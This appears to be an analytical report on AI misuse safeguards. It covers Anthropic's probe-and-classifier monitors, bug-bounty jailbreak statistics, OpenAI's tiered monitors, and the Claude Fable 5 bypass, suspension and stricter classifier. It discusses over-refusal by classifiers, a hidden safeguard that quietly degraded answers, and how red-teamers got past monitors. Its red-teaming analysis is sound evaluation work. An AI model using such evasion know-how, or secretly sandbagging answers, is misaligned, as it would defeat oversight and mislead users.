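Averaging two monitors' scores helps less when the monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each monitor's scores for attacks are normally distributed, with a mean two standard deviations above the threshold. Each monitor alone would miss 2.3% of attacks. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, averaging multiplies the standard deviation by √((1 + ρ)/2). With the threshold unchanged, the pair would miss the following shares of attacks.

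| Correlation between the two scores | Attacks missed by the pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely the monitors' rankings of the attack exchanges correlated. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less with each other than the two text classifiers did, even though the probe was trained on a text classifier's labels. A likely reason is that both text classifiers are fine-tuned language models that read the same text, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal activations.

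This measurement is indirect, since two monitors can also rank exchanges alike when both are right. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. This probably made little difference to the pair that includes the probe, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

The choice of attacks is a more serious problem. If the attackers were working against text classifiers, as participants in Anthropic's earlier bounties were, their attempts would be better suited to fooling them than to fooling a probe. The researchers also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test did not cover the very long prompts on which Google's simpler probes failed. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks'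 success rate.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. This may not hold in general, since Luo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks can have lower internal harm scores than failed ones. A better test is to let people attack the complete system, as Anthropic did.

### A month of traffic, and two refusal rates

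From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would stop about 500, or one in every 110 that the probe escalated.

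Anthropic's announcement compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 classifiers and reports an 87% drop, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is how much the refusal rate rose when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers, so it excludes requests that the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including harmful ones and those that the model would have refused by itself.

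Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 queries on its own, and a monitor flags 8, of which 3 are among those 100. The monitor flags 0.08% of queries but raises the refusal rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The new system's figure would therefore be at most 0.05% if it were measured as an increase in the refusal rate.

The older figure is also much less certain because it rests on only 19 extra refusals. The 2025 classifiers guarded a different model and covered only chemical weapons, while the newer system covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. These two measurements don't support a figure as precise as an 87% drop.

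Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems more fairly, using refusal rates on production traffic. The old pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade of two text classifiers 0.036%, and the combined system 0.050%. The combined system therefore refused about a third less than the old pair but more than either design in between. The probe's higher flag rate on scientific requests may partly explain this, though the systems guarded different models and their users may have asked different things.

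### One success in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic also paid people to attack the combined system, offering up to $35,000 for a successful method. It gave participants sample questions and the grading checklists, which helped them see what a useful answer had to contain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts.

They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight weapons questions. The table adds 95% ranges to the published counts, using the same method as before.

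| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The combined system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single event, which is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 events. The top of that range corresponds to 28.1 per million, well above the old pair's measured rate. If one more participant had succeeded, the combined system's rate would have doubled to 10.1 per million, higher than the rate of the cascade it replaced.

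Direct comparisons lead to the same conclusion. If the combined system were as easy to break as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in it about half the time, because they made fewer attempts on it. The data therefore provide no real evidence that it resists attacks better than that cascade. If it were as easy to break as the old pair, a result this good would happen about 15% of the time, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The real uncertainty is greater because the attempts were not independent, as with the exchange classifier's results. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after the first two campaigns.

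The time taken to develop attacks doesn't show that the combined system is harder to break. Its one successful attack took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break, and the five vulnerabilities in the earlier cascade took 33 hours on average. The results do support the conclusion that replacing the first text classifier with a probe cut the system's computation about eightfold without an obvious loss of resistance.

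The bounty is also weak evidence of how the system would fare against the most capable attackers. In the bounty for the cascade of two text classifiers, no single method drew answers to all eight questions with about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside that bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the combined system's bounty found no universal jailbreak, but that bounty was smaller, and similar experts might still break the system.

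Cunningham and colleagues report that faults in the software around the classifiers created effective jailbreaks during development, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. A cascade has more places for such faults because the software has to pass the exchange from one stage to the other while an answer is streaming.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also follows a first check that uses little compute with a second that uses more, but its first check mainly looks for a subject instead of harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model that reasons before it decides, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. The first tier combines text classifiers with classifiers that take Astra's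 activations as input, and a flag from any of them triggers the safety reasoner.

Some disguises work less well against a first tier that flags exchanges by subject. If an attacker makes a request about a virus look like homework, it is still about biology, so it goes to the second tier, the safety reasoner. To avoid that, the attacker has to hide the subject itself. But real homework about viruses also goes to the second tier, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many customers work in the monitored fields. Anthropic's probe instead tries to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones in the first tier. It can therefore pass most biology homework without a second check, but it can also mistake an attack for homework.

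The two designs also combine their stages differently. OpenAI leaves the final decision to the safety reasoner. Averaging in the subject classifier's score would make no sense, since that score contains little information about whether an answer is dangerous. Anthropic's system averages the scores from its two stages, with slightly more than half of the weight on the probe.

OpenAI's safety reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, the company's model with public weights that applies a written policy. A developer can change what such a model blocks by rewriting the policy, whereas Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain its classifiers. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that this kind of reasoning can take a lot of time and computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. *Exstill*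 (2026), a chip design paper that reviews these monitors, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoner in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses Astra's answer when a classifier that reads the model's activations finds signs that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then examines the answer, and the system either blocks or resumes it. This delays only users whose answers set off the activation classifier, whereas holding back the latest words of every answer, the option considered for Anthropic's first classifiers, would delay all users. OpenAI trains these activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

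OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two models from earlier in 2026. OpenAI reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than previous models' safeguards did. It acknowledged that the safeguards could also hinder harmless users, and let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

An outside test of Astra shows a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted requests into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, then tested Astra on them with its safeguards in place. The figures cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they do not show how much the monitors contributed.

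| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio's 4.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because its harmless requests all came from a biology test, while Anthropic measured all the traffic to a general chatbot.

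OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that this monitoring has become less dependable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had four private firms test its misuse safeguards and let them see which stage had blocked an attempt, information ordinary customers don't get. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing cyberattacks, and the company then added countermeasures. Those searches had access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, so an outside attacker would probably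 need longer to find the same weaknesses.

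## Claude Fable 5: a bypass, a suspension and a stricter classifier

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. The two have identical weights, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave Fable 5 stronger ones than any earlier Claude model had. The decision to sell the model to the general public therefore depended largely on those safeguards.

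### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers during conversations, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cybersecurity safeguard modelled on the combined probe and classifier that Anthropic published in January.

The January system covered only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Another safeguard, which applied to work on building advanced language models, operated in secret at first.

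When a request triggered these classifiers, a different model usually answered it. In Anthropic's apps, this was Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a notice naming the model that had replied. Anthropic's main API blocked the request and returned a reason, unless the developer had turned on fallback to another model.

A fallback only works as a safeguard if the second model can do less harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and must turn one into a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But an automated attacker that Anthropic built completed 57% of a set of short, simple attack tasks with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. A user whose request falls back to Opus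 4.8 may therefore still get help with an easy attack, but no more than Opus 4.8 already offers any customer.

The timing of a flag matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. On ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits against part of the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested the classifiers, found that they responded to the pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared. This makes the classifiers harder to evade with innocent wording, but the model does some of the work before the flag.

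Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to catch attacks spread over many requests.

### A margin of harmless requests

Anthropic knew that the classifiers would block many harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. An attacker who finds a small weakness may then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

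In a later post, Anthropic listed what the cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many, but block a large fraction |
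| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | allow |

The margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth. Biology had almost no boundary, because most questions on the subject triggered the fallback.

At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks in 2% of cases under its benchmark conditions, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, but benchmark questions are a poor guide to ordinary use. Neither number can be set directly beside the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's January system flagged, because a session contains many queries. If a session had 20 requests, each equally likely to trigger a classifier, the rate per request would be

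1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%

at the 5% limit, or about five times the January figure. The real ratio depends on how long sessions are and how flags cluster, and the new classifiers cover far more subjects.

The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of a set of sensitive but harmless prompts when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an app adds. Anthropic ran this test with the switch to Opus 4.8 active. A prompt that Opus 4.8 answered after the switch would presumably not count as a refusal, so the test doesn't measure the main drawback of these safeguards, which is that they send some harmless prompts to Opus 4.8.

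Users noticed the drawback immediately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Fable 5 was obviously the best model available, but complained that people were switched to Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

### What testers had found before launch

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the model's safeguards. Many tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead.

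| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack by an agent |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
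| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | five days to adapt an earlier method | one exploit for a Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 | about 20 hours | no jailbreak |

Testing found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's launch post highlights more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without one, but nearly all those hours went into the public bounty, which used a different probe, trained on Opus 4.8's activations. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could do.

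The government institute's result deserves the most weight, since its staff attacked the launch version and made quick progress. When Fable 5 went on sale, the institute was still testing and could not yet reliably use its jailbreaks to get complete long tasks from the model. It warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks in a hurry. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks with single harmful requests and got no harmful answers. This is consistent with the institute's partial success, which came from new jailbreaks that specialists made for this system.

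Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for "several days of continuous attack", so an early bypass was no great surprise, although its consequences were.

### June 12 to July 1

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

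On June 26 the government approved a partial return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 got its approval first presumably because officials can check a short list of known organisations but not the general public.

OpenAI was also affected that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

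### How serious was the bypass?

Few details of the government's case are known, but Sobhan reports that Washington invoked national security. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It is natural to worry about what else Fable 5 would do for someone who can get past its safeguards.

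Anthropic replied that the method had not unlocked any special capability. When it gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests within the safety margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. It added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

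This is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report but much weaker evidence about the method. If the researchers tried the method only on flaws that ordinary models can find, ordinary models will match every result, even if the method would also have worked on harder flaws. Anthropic states that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account describes no attempt to use it on harder targets.

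The exploit also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work. Anthropic itself lists exploit writing as high-risk dual use, a category the classifiers should always block. The bypass gave an attacker little, which is Anthropic's main argument, but it was more serious as a failure of the classifiers. A government deciding whether to trust the safeguards on a much more capable model has reason to care about that failure.

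### A scale for severity

Nobody had an agreed way to settle such an argument, and Anthropic proposed one. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners it began work on a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's early draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

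- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

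Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score zero too, since Haiku 4.5 could do what Fable 5 did. The draft scale therefore builds Anthropic's side of the June argument into its first step. This is reasonable, because an attacker gains nothing from tricking a guarded model into doing what an unguarded one does freely. But the score depends on how thoroughly somebody has explored the jailbreak. If a technique worked on everything but its finder had shown it only on easy flaws, it would score zero for capability gain, and nobody would go on to score its breadth, which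 is what makes it dangerous. An assessor would have to test the technique on hard tasks before giving it a zero, and the people best placed to run those tests are employed by the company whose model is being assessed.

The draft is also meant to guide how quickly a company responds. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws.

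### The stricter classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon technique. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% comes from a static test on one known technique, so it shows only that this particular bypass is closed. Outside confirmation is limited. Anthropic writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department had itself imposed the controls, so its researchers had no obvious motive to flatter the company. But their view reached the public through Anthropic's post, without numbers. It also covers the old safeguards as well as the new, so it doesn't show how much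 the repair added.

Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter classifier wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more. Programmers are among the heaviest users of such models, and the company itself lists debugging as a benign use, so even a small increase would affect many people. Reducing misses usually means accepting more false positives. In this case a government had made the consequences of one miss extremely severe, so during those weeks Anthropic had strong reason to accept many false flags in order to block a single bypass.

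### Refusing, falling back, or quietly doing worse

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. The original *System Card* stated that new interventions would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack safeguards of their own. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these interventions would act without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, deeplearning.ai's report on the launch, described the effect as degraded answers.

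Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days. From June 11, its system card described a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred the company to drop the whole category of restrictions.

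The explanation is somewhat persuasive. An attacker who gets a refusal knows at once that the attempt failed, and can use that feedback over a thousand attempts to search for wording that works. A visible fallback reveals just as much, but degraded answers reveal much less because the attacker can't easily distinguish a sabotaged answer from an ordinary mistake.

Honest users can't tell degraded answers from ordinary ones either. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and a researcher whose work the classifier mistook for a rival's would have paid that price for worse help without knowing it. She might have built on a bad answer, or published a comparison of models that was wrong about Fable 5. Nobody outside the company could have checked its claim of very few false positives, since people can't report an error they can't see. Representation rerouting can also wrongly answer an innocent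 question with nonsense, but the user can at least see that something went wrong. The secrecy probably offered limited protection against rival laboratories, because the system card had announced the safeguard and a rival has the staff and money to run the same task on several models and compare the results.

A needless refusal annoys a user more than a needless but visible fallback to Opus 4.8, which answers most questions well. Suppose the refusal causes 10 units of annoyance and the fallback causes 2. A developer using fallbacks could then make five times as many mistakes for the same total annoyance. This allowed Anthropic to block nearly all of biology at launch, a policy that would have been hard to defend if each block had left the user with nothing. But the lower annoyance also removes some of the pressure to improve the classifier, and the estimate of 2 is too low for users whose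 work needs abilities that the weaker model lacks.

### Security work and verified access

Those users include the security professionals Anthropic most wants to help. The company concedes that high-risk dual-use requests are part of their daily work. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network, with permission, to show where it is weak. The gap between the two models in the Firefox test measures what these professionals lose. ALICE, another firm that tested the safeguards, found that they blocked borderline requests inconsistently. For a security team, that may be nearly as bad as a strict rule, because the team can't plan around unpredictable blocking.

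Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's account, and he gave no figures.

A better classifier would help only partly. As Anthropic points out, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Two people can send the same words and produce much the same activations when only one of them has a contract. A monitor can't detect the contract because it is in neither the text nor the model, so someone has to check it separately. Anthropic now offers several ways to do so.

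| Programme | Who can join | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | people with dual-use security work | Opus 4.8 for that work |
| Project Glasswing | vetted defenders of critical software | Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

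The first of these gives verified penetration testers the weaker model, so it does not close the gap that the Firefox test measured. Only Glasswing does, and it began with a small group. Anthropic said at launch that it planned a broader scheme through which security organisations could apply for access. TechSpot reports that access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, is limited to approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A freelance researcher or small firm that lacks the standing to get approval will probably keep getting the fallback model.

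Verification also moves some of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. Someone who stole an account at an approved organisation could use the model with the safeguards already off.

### Changes up to November 2026

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now mostly get answers from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and the company admits that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

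The 85% drop is in fallbacks of every kind, not just false positives. If 1,000 biology requests fell back before the change and 150 after it, the 850 that no longer did might all be harmless, or might include a few that the old classifier was right to stop. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses such content. Most of the 850 were surely harmless, since the old classifier blocked nearly everything in biology, so the improvement for ordinary users is probably real.

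Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that this version is again one model with two levels of safeguards. Axios reports that medical and biology questions would meet 85% fewer interventions and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure may be the August improvement again. Both figures also come from the company, and they are relative, so a security team can't use them to work out how often it will still be interrupted.

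Anthropic has also added a check that runs after each answer. Since June, in much of its traffic, Claude has assessed the safety of each conversation in a note that the user doesn't see. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports the company's finding that, on Fable 5, the check caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These detection rates don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. A 1% false positive rate means about 10,000 wrong flags per million conversations, which explains why the check only passes cases on for review.

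So far there is little public evidence of serious misuse of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable 5 was on sale for about two of those nine months and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

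The 30-day retention rule had also been a problem for businesses that do not let a supplier keep their data at all. In November Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it helps these customers spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi), automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns and opens a case, the customer's security team reads the flagged conversations, and Anthropic receives information about the case but can't read the text. This should work well against an intruder or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because its own staff review the evidence.
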